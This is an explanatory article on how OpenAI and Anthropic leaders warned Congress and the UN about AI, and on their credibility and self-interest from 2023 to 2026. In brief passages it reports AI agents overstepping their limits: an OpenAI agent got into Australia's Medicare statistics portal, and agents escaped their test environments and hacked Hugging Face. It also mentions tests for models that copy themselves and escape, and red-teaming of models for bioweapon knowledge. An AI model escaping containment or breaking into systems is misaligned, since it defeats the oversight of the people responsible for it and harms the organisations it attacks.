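# AI company leaders' warnings to Congress and governments: credibility and self-interest

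## Through what channels do AI company leaders warn lawmakers?

Since 2023, the leaders of the American artificial intelligence (AI) companies OpenAI and Anthropic have warned the US Congress, other governments and the UN Security Council that AI could do grave harm, and have proposed rules to prevent it. Both companies build and sell frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so their leaders are warning about technology they sell.

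Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) that the company's purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, a machine that could do most intellectual work as well as a person) benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit then controlled the business and capped what investors could earn from it, and Altman offered this structure as a reason to believe that the mission came first. OpenAI dropped the caps in a 2025 restructuring, though the nonprofit kept control.

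Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI and became Anthropic's chief executive, and Jack Clark, a former journalist who had run OpenAI's policy work. Amodei explained the founding in an open letter of 30 November 2026. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) highlights a passage in which he wrote that a new company could "greatly reduce the risk" from other developers' models as well as from its own. By that account, Anthropic planned from the start to change how its competitors behave, and asking governments for rules is one obvious way to do that.

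### Congressional hearings

Witnesses need a committee's invitation to testify, and committee staff often interview candidates first. According to the Congressional Research Service's guide *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), Senate committees generally try to hear a range of views but may choose to hear only one side. Senators of the minority party have a formal right to call their own witnesses on at least one day, but they rarely invoke it because the two parties usually agree on the witness list. Most people accept an invitation, since a hearing is a good place to publicise their views, and a committee can subpoena those who decline. Committees may also give celebrity witnesses a prominent place in the line-up to draw press coverage, which may be why a famous chief executive features prominently at a hearing.

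The witness files written testimony at least a day before the hearing, then summarises it aloud and takes questions. Written testimony lets a company choose which point to emphasise. For example, Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December 2025 that if senators remembered only one point, it should be the one about access to advanced AI chips (Chhabra, 2025).

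A witness loses that control during questioning, at least in principle. In a companion guide on testimony, the Congressional Research Service notes that some committees give each senator five minutes per witness until everyone present has had a turn, and that staff often draft the questions. Five minutes is a short time to question a specialist closely on a technical claim, but senators can send further questions in writing afterwards, and committees may print the answers with the rest of the hearing. The committee must also post a transcript or recording of a public hearing within 21 business days. Hearings leave a fuller record than any other channel, and the only one that includes hostile questioning.

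Lying to Congress can be a crime, but the laws against it are narrow. Most committees rarely put witnesses under oath at hearings on legislation; they do so more often in investigations and confirmations. A sworn witness who lies about something material risks a perjury charge. An unsworn witness can be charged under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, which covers knowingly false statements in a committee's investigation or review. Either offence carries up to five years in prison. These laws apply only to statements that a prosecutor can show the speaker knew to be false, such as an invented test result. Much of what AI leaders tell Congress is forecast, and a forecast that AI might become catastrophic within a few years is close to impossible to prosecute.

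Legislatures in other countries also hold inquiries, and an invitation to one may amount to a demand for an explanation. *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an Australian Senate inquiry asked both men to appear after an OpenAI agent (a model that acts on computer systems by itself) got into the country's Medicare statistics portal.

### Closed briefings

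A closed briefing is a private meeting with officials or legislators that leaves no public transcript. A company has a legitimate reason to hold one if, for example, it finds that its model can break into computer systems, because officials may need details that would be unsafe to make public. But only the people in the room can object to what the company says, so an outside scientist who would have spotted an exaggeration has no chance to challenge it.

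The best-known closed-door meeting is the forum that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held on 13 September 2023. Altman and other technology executives met senators alongside researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates. The press was shut out, so the public learned only what participants chose to say as they left or in statements they released.

According to the Congressional Research Service, a committee that holds a formal meeting behind closed doors must still keep a transcript or recording unless a majority of its members vote otherwise, but it doesn't have to post it. A conversation in a senator's office need not be recorded at all. Federal lobbying reports list the issues a company lobbied on and what it spent, but not what anyone said. It is therefore usually hard to judge whether the leaders say the same thing in private as in public.

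### UN Security Council briefings

The fifteen-member UN Security Council can hear from outsiders under rule 39 of its rules of procedure, which allows it to invite "other persons, whom it considers competent for the purpose" to supply information on matters within its remit. *Rare rule 39 vote on inviting a briefer* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) reproduces the rule in full. These guests take part without a vote, according to the United Nations' account of the rules.

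The presidency of the Council rotates monthly, and the country holding it typically proposes the guests. If another member objects and asks for a vote, the invitation needs nine votes in favour, and no permanent member can veto it. Refusals are rare; Sievers and Daws count three under rule 39 up to October 2020. In the last of these, Russia had proposed José Bustani, a former head of the chemical weapons watchdog, as a briefer on Syria, and he got three votes. The Russian ambassador then read out Bustani's remarks as part of Russia's own speech.

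An AI executive usually reaches the Council because one government wanted a meeting on AI and wanted that executive there. Britain made the Council's first formal meeting on AI a signature event of its July 2023 presidency, a few months before it was due to host a summit on AI safety. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) listed the expected outside briefers as Clark and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. South Korea chose differently for its September 2025 debate, for which Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) named two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi, and no company executive.

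In September 2026, France again invited AI company leaders to address the UN Security Council. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) lists Bengio as the first speaker and Altman as the second, followed by Amodei and Clément Delangue by video link. Delangue runs Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in July a swarm of agents from Altman's company, OpenAI, had escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face.

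UN briefers take no oath and face little of the cross-examination that a senator can attempt. In the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), the president thanks Clark and gives the floor directly to the next briefer. Disagreement comes later, in speeches by governments. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that at the 2026 session the British foreign secretary said the executives were right, while the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed any new global governance structure. Kratsios was arguing with the other governments at least as much as with Altman and Amodei.

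The UN publishes a word-for-word record of its public meetings, so anyone can check a briefer's later claims against it. Clark also posted the prepared text of the 2023 speech in *AI Safety and Corporate Power* and noted that it differs from the delivered version by about twenty words.

### Open letters and essays

AI company leaders can publish warnings without an invitation, at a time and length they choose, and without being interrupted. Amodei does this often. The letter of November 2026 set out five branches of safety regulation for Congress. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay published that January, covered the major risks he expected and what policymakers might do about them.

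Anyone can respond to such a piece, but its author need not reply. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, reviewed the January essay's policy recommendations that same month. Legislators sometimes respond in writing too. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, reported that Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei in October to complain of an "alarmist approach" and "panic-inducing" comments. The timing was pointed because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

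Joint letters gain signers by being less precise. In July 2026, more than a thousand people from the industry asked Washington for a way to slow AI development. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, this letter differed from earlier ones because its signers were engineers and executives close to the most advanced work rather than outside critics. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing progress, but it did not ask for a pause. Such a limited request was probably necessary to get so many employees of rival firms to sign.

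Letters and essays stay public, usually on a site the author controls, and no committee rule or oath applies to them. But Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so the law against misleading investors applies to what its executives publish.

### Why builders get a hearing

The companies argue that lawmakers should listen to them partly because whoever trains a model sees what it can do before anyone else does. OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that advocating for good policy would not be enough and that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities itself. In his 2023 testimony, Altman repeated the commitment to "serving as a technical leader in AI" as a means to the company's larger aims.

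AI company leaders can also give lawmakers evidence about their own models. Altman told senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4, then its newest model, before releasing it, and that the model refused requests for disallowed content more than 99% of the time. He also mentioned that OpenAI had arranged for an outside group to test whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions autonomously. A university researcher in 2023 could not have produced most of this evidence.

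Building AI products also helps company leaders get invited to speak to governments. Altman argued that releasing products gradually had brought others into the debate more effectively than if they had never used the tools. His own experience fits this argument, since his first Senate hearing came six months after the release of ChatGPT. Clark similarly described the UN invitation as a sign that AI had gone from a neglected policy topic to a concern of the major powers.

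Senators could not check the 99% figure either. Clark told the Security Council that without agreed standards for testing frontier systems, "private-sector actors enjoy an information advantage when dealing with Governments." Clark wanted governments to invest in their own testing, and warned that the world otherwise risked regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated companies rather than the public. Although Clark co-founded one of those companies, he described the problem about as clearly as any critic has. This information gap has since narrowed somewhat. Fortune reported that by the summer of 2026, US officials were reaching their own conclusions about what new models could do, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one model after they did so.

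Better testing would help with the information problem. It would do nothing about motive. A builder who asks for rules has a stake in where the lines fall:

- Licensing is a rule that a company needs government permission, which can be withdrawn, to build or release certain models.
- A threshold is the level of computing power, spending, revenue or capability above which a rule applies.
- An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot call it back after release.

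A licence that a large company can afford might keep a small one out, and a rule that demands continuing control over a model could be impossible for an open-weight developer to meet. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that unless its revenue keeps accelerating, Anthropic "cannot afford for AI to lose its effective oligopoly." Doescher infers this from the company's finances, and the inference would hold whether or not Amodei believes the warnings. Anthropic's stock soared on the day Amodei shared the November letter, according to Nitzberg (2026), in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*, but one day's trading cannot show whether investors expected the rules to help the company or were reacting to something else.

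### Main appearances, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Forum | Speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law | Sam Altman |
| 18 July 2023 | UN Security Council | Jack Clark |
| 25 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law | Dario Amodei |
| 13 September 2023 | Schumer's Senate forum on AI (closed) | Sam Altman |
| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee | Sam Altman |
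| 25 June 2025 | House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Jack Clark |
| 2 December 2025 | Senate Foreign Relations Committee | Tarun Chhabra |
| 23 September 2026 | UN Security Council | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei |

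## What did Altman and Amodei tell the Senate in 2023?

Altman and Amodei both testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023, Altman on 16 May and Amodei on 25 July. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. Both executives wanted the government to require tests of the most powerful models before release. Altman discussed many harms and backed a new licensing agency, while Amodei spent most of his time on the danger of biological weapons and estimated when that danger could arise.

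Blumenthal swore in the witnesses both times, though the oath mattered for only a few statements of fact.

### The harms Altman described

Blumenthal opened the May hearing by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He then quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked him what his biggest nightmare was.

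Altman took up the suggestion and talked about jobs. He said GPT-4 would automate some away entirely, but better ones would follow. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who was also testifying, said Altman had never named his worst fear and that it probably wasn't unemployment. Given another chance to answer, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

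This warning is nearly empty as a forecast. It gives no mechanism or date, so nothing could ever show it to be false. Even so, another witness at the July hearing quoted it to the senators as "it could go terribly wrong." Altman neither repeated nor withdrew the older claim about human extinction.

Altman was more specific about elections. Hawley described a paper that used language models to predict how people would answer opinion surveys, and asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use such predictions to steer voters. Altman said the models' ability to persuade and manipulate, including through one-on-one disinformation, was one of his areas of greatest concern, with a presidential election a year away. He also worried that people would stop checking models' answers as the models became more accurate. When senators later asked what regulators should test for, he said they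 should check whether a model could copy itself onto outside computers or help someone create a new biological agent.

Altman was reassuring about the product OpenAI was then selling. He called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature," and said the benefits of what the company had released so far "vastly outweigh the risks." His warnings, and most of the regulation he asked for, concerned models that did not exist yet.

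### The licensing plan

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose if they were king or queen for a day. Altman gave three:

1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away.
2. The government would set safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can replicate itself and escape. A model would have to pass before anyone deployed it.
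3. Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

This went further than Altman's written testimony, which didn't mention a new agency. In it, he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold, with safety standards that a broad group of experts would update. With registration alone, the government would know that a model exists but couldn't refuse to allow it, as it could with licensing.

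The firmer version emerged during the hearing. Before Kennedy's turn, Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI with nuclear power plants and asked whether AI tools should need a licence. Altman said OpenAI had been calling for that. When Graham asked whether a new agency should oversee the tools, Altman replied, "We'd be enthusiastic about that." Graham then asked whether the agency should be able to revoke a licence, and Altman said it clearly should. Graham proposed both ideas in public, but it is harder to say who first thought of them, because Blumenthal mentioned that the witnesses had also met senators privately.

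Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked how a licensing law should define what it covers. Altman said the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though it would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do. When Ossoff pressed for examples, Altman named models that can persuade people or influence their behaviour and models that can help create novel biological agents.

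Altman wanted lighter rules for developers below the licensing threshold. He told Ossoff that a new law should not stop smaller companies, open-source developers or researchers working at a smaller scale. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, later asked what could go wrong with an agency. Altman said it could slow American industry so much that China or someone else moved ahead, or impose a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company couldn't. He said "the regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google" and the few others in the lead. He added that smaller developers would still have to comply with some rules, because a smaller model can also cause great harm. Altman's stated intention doesn't settle whether a licence would in practice have hurt OpenAI or its rivals more.

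Altman's testimony also left unclear when OpenAI would have needed its first licence. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that the scheme was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, which might take a long time, and not for what models could do in 2023. Yet persuasion was one of the two thresholds he gave Ossoff, and he had told Hawley that he was already nervous about persuasion at the next election. A persuasion threshold, read strictly, might have covered GPT-4 or its immediate successor. Altman promised to send Ossoff's office a more careful list.

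Altman's answers were vaguer when a rule would have immediately cost OpenAI money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked him to commit to not training on songwriters' copyrighted work without their consent. Altman said creators deserved control and should benefit, but he didn't make the commitment. When Graham asked whether someone harmed by the tool could sue, he replied that this was beyond his area. Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and suggested lawsuits instead, asking, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Altman thought people already could, and agreed that clearer laws would be good. But he supported some near-term duties, including labels on AI-generated images and a right for users to keep their data out of training.

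Altman's answer about a pause is harder to explain by self-interest. Hawley asked about an open letter that called for a six-month moratorium on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he disagreed with the letter's framing. He wanted audits and safety standards that a model must pass, "not a calendar clock pause." If he was right about OpenAI's plans, a six-month freeze would have disrupted the company little and kept competitors from overtaking it. A purely self-interested witness might have endorsed the letter, unless he feared that six months would turn into years.

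Altman's enthusiasm for licensing didn't last. By May 2025, he was among the executives urging the Senate to take a hands-off approach, according to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

### What IBM and Marcus wanted instead

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, also asked for regulation, but her proposal would not have restricted OpenAI's training runs. She argued for what IBM calls precision regulation, which sets rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Congress would define which uses are high-risk and put the strictest rules on those. Companies would have to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, they would also have to assess how their systems perform on tests for bias and other harms, and attest that they had done so.

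Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency. Montgomery said she didn't think so, because existing regulators could act within their own fields, and Graham told her he couldn't understand that answer. But she later agreed with Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that one could imagine needing a specialised agency. Hirono raised the best objection to IBM's approach. The same general-purpose model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so it is hard to classify under a law that sorts systems by use.

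Like Altman, Marcus wanted an agency, and probably a stronger one. He modeled it on the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews drugs before they go on sale. A developer would have to show outside scientists that a system's benefits outweighed its harms before releasing it to about 100 million people. The agency would keep monitoring the system after release and could order a recall. Marcus also asked for public money for safety research and for companies to disclose what they train their models on.

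| | Altman | Montgomery | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the strictest rules | A model's capabilities, or the computing power behind it | A high-risk use | Release to a very large public |
| Main duty | Hold a licence, pass tests, submit to audits | Disclose and assess impact | Make a safety case before release |
| New agency | Yes | Initially no | Yes, at cabinet level |

What triggers regulation matters more than which agency enforces it. Marcus's proposal would have required a review of a product as popular as ChatGPT in 2023, while Altman's licence would have applied only later. Montgomery's proposal would have put much of the work on whoever uses a model to screen job applicants or inform voters. IBM sold AI to businesses and told the senators it had no consumer platform, so each company proposed a rule that suited its own business fairly well, though that doesn't make either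 rule a bad one.

Marcus also gave Welch the clearest warning of the day about regulatory capture. He said a badly designed regulatory system could look like action while its burdens keep out "the little players." He fully agreed with the perils Altman had listed and added this one to them.

### Amodei's forecast

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, began by asking why anyone should build AI if it is so dangerous. He gave three answers. First, AI could bring enormous benefits, for instance in treating cancer. Second, if the United States gave it up, adversaries would get it instead. Third, research on making powerful AI safe often needs powerful AI, so a company at the frontier can develop safeguards and foresee problems.

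He then sorted the risks by date:

- **Short-term risks** were already present or about to be: bias, privacy, copyright, misinformation and factual errors.
- **Medium-term risks** would arrive in two to three years, when models might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them for large-scale destruction, above all with biology.
- **Long-term risks** would come from models that act on their own and that people might fail to control. At the extreme, they could threaten humanity as a whole.

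Amodei called the long-term risks "at least potentially real" and said that he and other companies' chief executives had signed a public statement about them. But he thought they were too abstract to legislate on directly, and proposed treating the nearer dangers as practice for handling them. So he asked the subcommittee to concentrate on the medium term, where he saw "extraordinarily grave threats to US national security."

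Amodei based the two-to-three-year figure on how quickly AI models were growing more powerful. He wrote that a model's power is roughly the product of the number of chips used in training, the speed of each chip, and the effectiveness of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, while chip speed was doubling every one to two years and algorithmic efficiency about once a year. Multiplying these rates gives growth by a factor of roughly 6 to 20 a year, or about 30 to 8,000 over two to three years.

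That is a very wide range, but it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. The formula doesn't show how much extra computing it takes before a chatbot can talk a novice through a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. For that step, Amodei relied on a study Anthropic had just carried out.

### The biosecurity study

Amodei said that some steps in making a biological weapon require specialist knowledge that people could not find on Google or in textbooks. Over six months, Anthropic worked with outside biosecurity experts to test whether AI models could supply this knowledge, and found that they could fill in some of the steps, "incompletely and unreliably." Extrapolating from this, Amodei said there was "a substantial risk" that within two to three years models could fill in every step they still got wrong, which would give many more people the technical ability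 to carry out a large-scale attack unless suitable safeguards were in place.

Amodei did not always include the condition at the end of his written forecast. When he read out his opening statement, according to another *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he gave the same forecast without it. Answering Blumenthal later, he said the biological risks were "likely to come in two to three years," which is a stronger claim than a substantial risk. Near the end of the hearing he restored the condition and named the years, saying Congress should aim for 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024," and that without restraints in place by then "we're gonna have a really bad time." Anyone checking whether the forecast came true has to choose one of these versions. The written one is the fairest choice, since Amodei had time to word it carefully, but it is also the hardest to refute, because if no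 attack happens, the guardrails may have worked.

Amodei told the senators very little about how the study worked. He said he was describing it at "a very coarse level of detail" and offered any senator a fuller private briefing. He did not name the experts or say how many questions they asked, how they scored the answers, or whether they compared the model with an ordinary internet search. Instead, he cited the reaction of the officials and researchers whom Anthropic had briefed, "all of whom found our results disquieting." Some secrecy was reasonable, because a full list of the questions and the best answers would be dangerous, but he could have safely said how many questions there were.

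Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* describes more than 150 hours of work with the experts, or about four weeks full-time for one person. The experts used a version of the model without the public version's monitoring and enforcement tools, and they concluded that frontier models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge.

The other document is a December 2023 statement that Rocco Casagrande, executive chair of the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, wrote for one of Schumer's Senate forums. Anthropic had hired the firm to do this kind of testing from February that year, so the work overlaps with Amodei's six months, although Amodei named no partner. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023) describes several dozen questions covering the whole path to a weapon. The testers put each question to the model at least ten times because its answers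 could vary. The model answered almost all of them correctly at least some of the time.

The testers also tried versions that simulated how models had performed several months or a year earlier. They asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, and the simulated older versions did significantly worse. This supports a forecast much better than anything in Amodei's testimony, because it shows the dangerous ability itself improving over time, whereas Amodei had shown only growth in chips and algorithms.

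Casagrande also acknowledged that no one had yet run a large enough experiment to show how much a model helps an attacker compared with a search engine or a library. In a small trial with the research organisation RAND, some teams had planned an attack on paper with a language model, while others had only the internet. The teams with a model did better on the operational side of the plan, but not significantly better on the science, which was the main subject of Amodei's warning. The trial doesn't refute him, because it had few teams and many of the participants were new to language models, but it does suggest that a senator who heard only the testimony would have thought the evidence stronger than it was.

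### Amodei's three recommendations

Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines and chips to the trained models on company servers. The aim was to keep all of these away from hostile states and criminals. Anthropic would bear part of the burden, since he wanted companies like his to meet strict cybersecurity standards.

Amodei also asked for a testing and auditing regime. New models would have to pass safety tests at regular points during training and again before release, with priority given to national security risks such as biology. He described the tests as applying to "new and more powerful models" in one sentence and "all models" in another, and he gave no threshold. He didn't use the word "licence", but a rule that forbids release until a model passes is close to a licensing requirement. He acknowledged that, because AI systems are so hard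 to control, strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development," and that this might be necessary. Putting this in writing was awkward for Anthropic, which had launched a new model, Claude 2, that same month.

Third, Amodei asked for money to measure AI's risks, both for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, and for a planned national computing resource that would let researchers outside the companies study the models. He wrote that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and that developers could not easily discover everything a model might do wrong until the public was using it. He told Blumenthal that if nobody could measure the danger, the rest of the regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp."

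In his account, controlling the supply chain would preserve the American lead, which would give the country time to impose strict tests at home, and better measurement would make those tests meaningful. The argument depends on rivals being close enough to exploit a slowdown.

### What the builders knew that the academics did not

Amodei testified beside two eminent computer scientists, Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Comparing their testimony with his can help show which of his arguments had to come from someone who builds AI.

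The most valuable things Altman and Amodei told the Senate were also the hardest for anyone in the room to check. An outside academic could have put questions to the public version of Claude, but could not have repeated Amodei's biology tests on older versions or on one without safeguards. Altman said under oath that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5, which only the company knew.

Any well-informed expert could have said most of the rest, and the experts on this panel did. In Hendrix's transcript, Bengio warned that AI might escape human control, and Russell explained that nobody understands how large language models work internally. All three witnesses wanted outside testing. People who had never worked at an AI company could also get figures on chips and algorithms, although Amodei could add that he had helped document the trend while at OpenAI.

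The academics, Russell and Bengio, were if anything more demanding than Amodei. Russell wanted the government to force companies to withdraw any system that broke certain rules, and he answered with a flat no when Blackburn asked whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself. Bengio wanted licences, and thought that research on defending humanity against rogue AI should not be done by for-profit companies. Both wanted a single national agency, while Amodei said he was "very agnostic" about whether a new agency or existing ones did the work, as long as it happened fast.

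Amodei's warning about open-weight models is a good test of self-interest, because Anthropic's more closed approach would gain from limits on them. He said that the models released so far posed relatively limited risks but that larger ones were on "a very dangerous path," since their developers could not cut off anyone who misused them. Bengio, a lifelong advocate of open source with no model to sell, went further and suggested that governments stop companies from releasing more of the large ones. His agreement makes commercial motive a poor explanation for the claim, though it doesn't prove the claim is true. Amodei also differed from Altman, who had called the work of open-source developers "amazing" and wanted to protect it.

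Amodei had written that giving up AI would hand it to adversaries. Russell, an academic who had visited China's main AI institutions the month before, said that Americans had "slightly overstated" the present threat from China and that Chinese developers had mostly built "copycat systems" inferior to the American ones. He did not doubt their ambition, but if he was right about 2023, the United States could have slowed down more than Amodei's argument implied. Amodei had no special knowledge to dispute this, and when Hawley asked about restricting Chinese-made components, Amodei said he didn't know a great deal about the subject, even though supply chains were at the top of his list.

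Bengio, an academic, was also loose with numbers. He told the senators that good regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of a hundred," but gave no calculation. He was more cautious than Amodei about timing, saying human-level AI might be a few years or a couple of decades away. Blumenthal nevertheless told the panel that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away," though none of them had said so. In his reply, Amodei again gave separate forecasts of two to three years for biological risks and longer, though perhaps not a whole lot longer, for truly autonomous models.

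### Who owns the companies

The senators asked about money, though seldom for long. After Altman laid out his three-part plan in May, Kennedy remarked that he must make a lot of money. Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, and Kennedy's time then ran out.

The answer removed the most obvious reason to distrust Altman, that rules favouring OpenAI would raise the value of his own shares. But Kennedy didn't ask about holdings through investment funds, or about stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. A chief executive can also want the company to win without owning shares in it. The written testimony contains a small example of how these interests can overlap. It presents the legal software company Harvey and the language-learning app Speak as satisfied customers, and only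 the references show that the source was OpenAI's own startup fund announcing its first investments.

Microsoft's stake was much larger, and Altman did disclose it. He said the company had invested billions of dollars but had no board seat and no control. Marcus was unconvinced and told the senators that OpenAI had become "largely beholden to Microsoft." Altman also said OpenAI would not have a business model based on advertising, and so had no reason to keep people looking at a screen. He answered "I wouldn't say never" when Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever run advertisements.

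Hawley questioned Amodei more persistently in July. He asked how much of Anthropic Google owned. Amodei didn't remember exactly and guessed a low double-digit percentage. Hawley read out press reports that Google had invested $300 million for at least a tenth of the company, and Amodei agreed that they sounded broadly right. He said Google had no board seats and the relationship was mostly about hardware, since the investment came with a commitment to spend money on cloud computing. Hawley asked whether Google might build Claude into its search engine. Amodei said that wasn't happening at present but would not speak for the future. Hawley's point was that a company's good intentions matter less than who controls it, and that a handful of companies controlling AI was "a huge, huge problem."

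Booker had raised the same worry with Altman in May, citing Microsoft's backing of OpenAI and Google's of Anthropic. Altman agreed with the premise. He said many people would build models, but only a few companies could afford to train the most advanced ones, and those companies would need "incredible scrutiny." He argued that cheap access would spread the benefits, since thousands of businesses could build products on OpenAI's models. Booker had heard similar promises about earlier technologies and doubted that anything so expensive to build could distribute power widely.

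Altman also saw an advantage in having few companies at the frontier, because the government would have fewer to keep "a careful eye on," though he said consumers needed a choice. A regulator who finds a small industry easier to supervise has a reason to keep it small, and Blumenthal warned at the hearing that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger."

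## How has their message to Congress changed since 2023?

OpenAI has reversed its position twice. Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, told senators in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous," and agreed in September 2026 that AI development had to slow down. Anthropic has been steadier, though its leaders asked for somewhat less in 2025 than in 2023, and then for far more. By November 2026, Amodei wanted a law letting the government stop a company from even training a model.

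### OpenAI turns against approvals

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. The hearing was about winning the AI race, and its chair, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, opposed most AI regulation. The other witnesses came from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, so the panel had no critic from outside the industry, as Marcus had been in 2023.

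Altman mostly asked for more electricity, more data centres and faster permits to build them. OpenAI was then building a huge data centre in Cruz's home state. Altman said it was hard to tell how far ahead of China America was, but that the lead was "not a huge amount of time."

Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to copy the European Union and make AI companies get approval in advance. According to Lima-Strong's transcript, Altman replied that it would be "disastrous." The question was loaded, because EU law makes developers of the largest general-purpose models assess and document their risks but doesn't make them get a licence. Altman's own 2023 licensing plan came closest to what Cruz described.

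By 2025, the future models that Altman's 2023 licensing plan was meant to cover were arriving, which weakened any defence that the plan didn't apply yet. One of his 2023 examples of a licensing threshold was the ability to help create novel biological agents, and in February 2025 OpenAI had published test results suggesting that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Altman told the Commerce Committee that self-regulation wasn't enough, but he also said he had grown more afraid of rules going too far and wanted a single light-touch federal framework instead of fifty state ones.

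Altman took a similar position in Washington in June 2026. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he urged lawmakers to reject mandatory approvals before release and instead fund testing at the Commerce Department. This kept half of the 2023 plan. Officials would learn what a new model could do, which would narrow the information gap Clark had described to the UN, but they couldn't block a model based on the results. House Speaker Mike Johnson met Altman on that visit. According to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026), Johnson called the meeting very good and productive, and described a light-touch framework to prevent some of the harms.

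Altman was back within weeks, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* that he was due to see Senator Mark Warner. *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (The American Bazaar, 2026) lists the breach, OpenAI's new models and future regulation among the topics of his meetings that week. The briefings were closed, so it is unclear whether he still opposed approvals by the end of July.

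*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that by mid-September OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), published the same day, described a draft by Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm) and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state laws on the same matter (preemption). If this was the text under discussion in the Commerce talks, in about three months OpenAI had gone from opposing a government veto to supporting negotiations over one, and it stood to get the single national framework it had wanted since 2025.

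### Anthropic asks for less in 2025

Anthropic's leaders also adapted to the new Congress. On 25 June 2025, Clark testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which studies competition with China. He said extremely powerful AI could arrive by the end of 2026, and he asked for tighter controls on chip exports and more government testing of models. He presented safety as part of winning the competition, because a country gains little from being first if it can't control the AI it deploys.

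Amodei published an op-ed in the *New York Times* the same month, opposing a push by some Republicans to stop states from regulating AI without passing any federal rules in their place. He proposed a national transparency standard requiring frontier developers to publish how they test their models and what they do about the risks. This was weaker than the mandatory tests he had asked for in 2023, because a company that publishes an alarming test result can still release the model.

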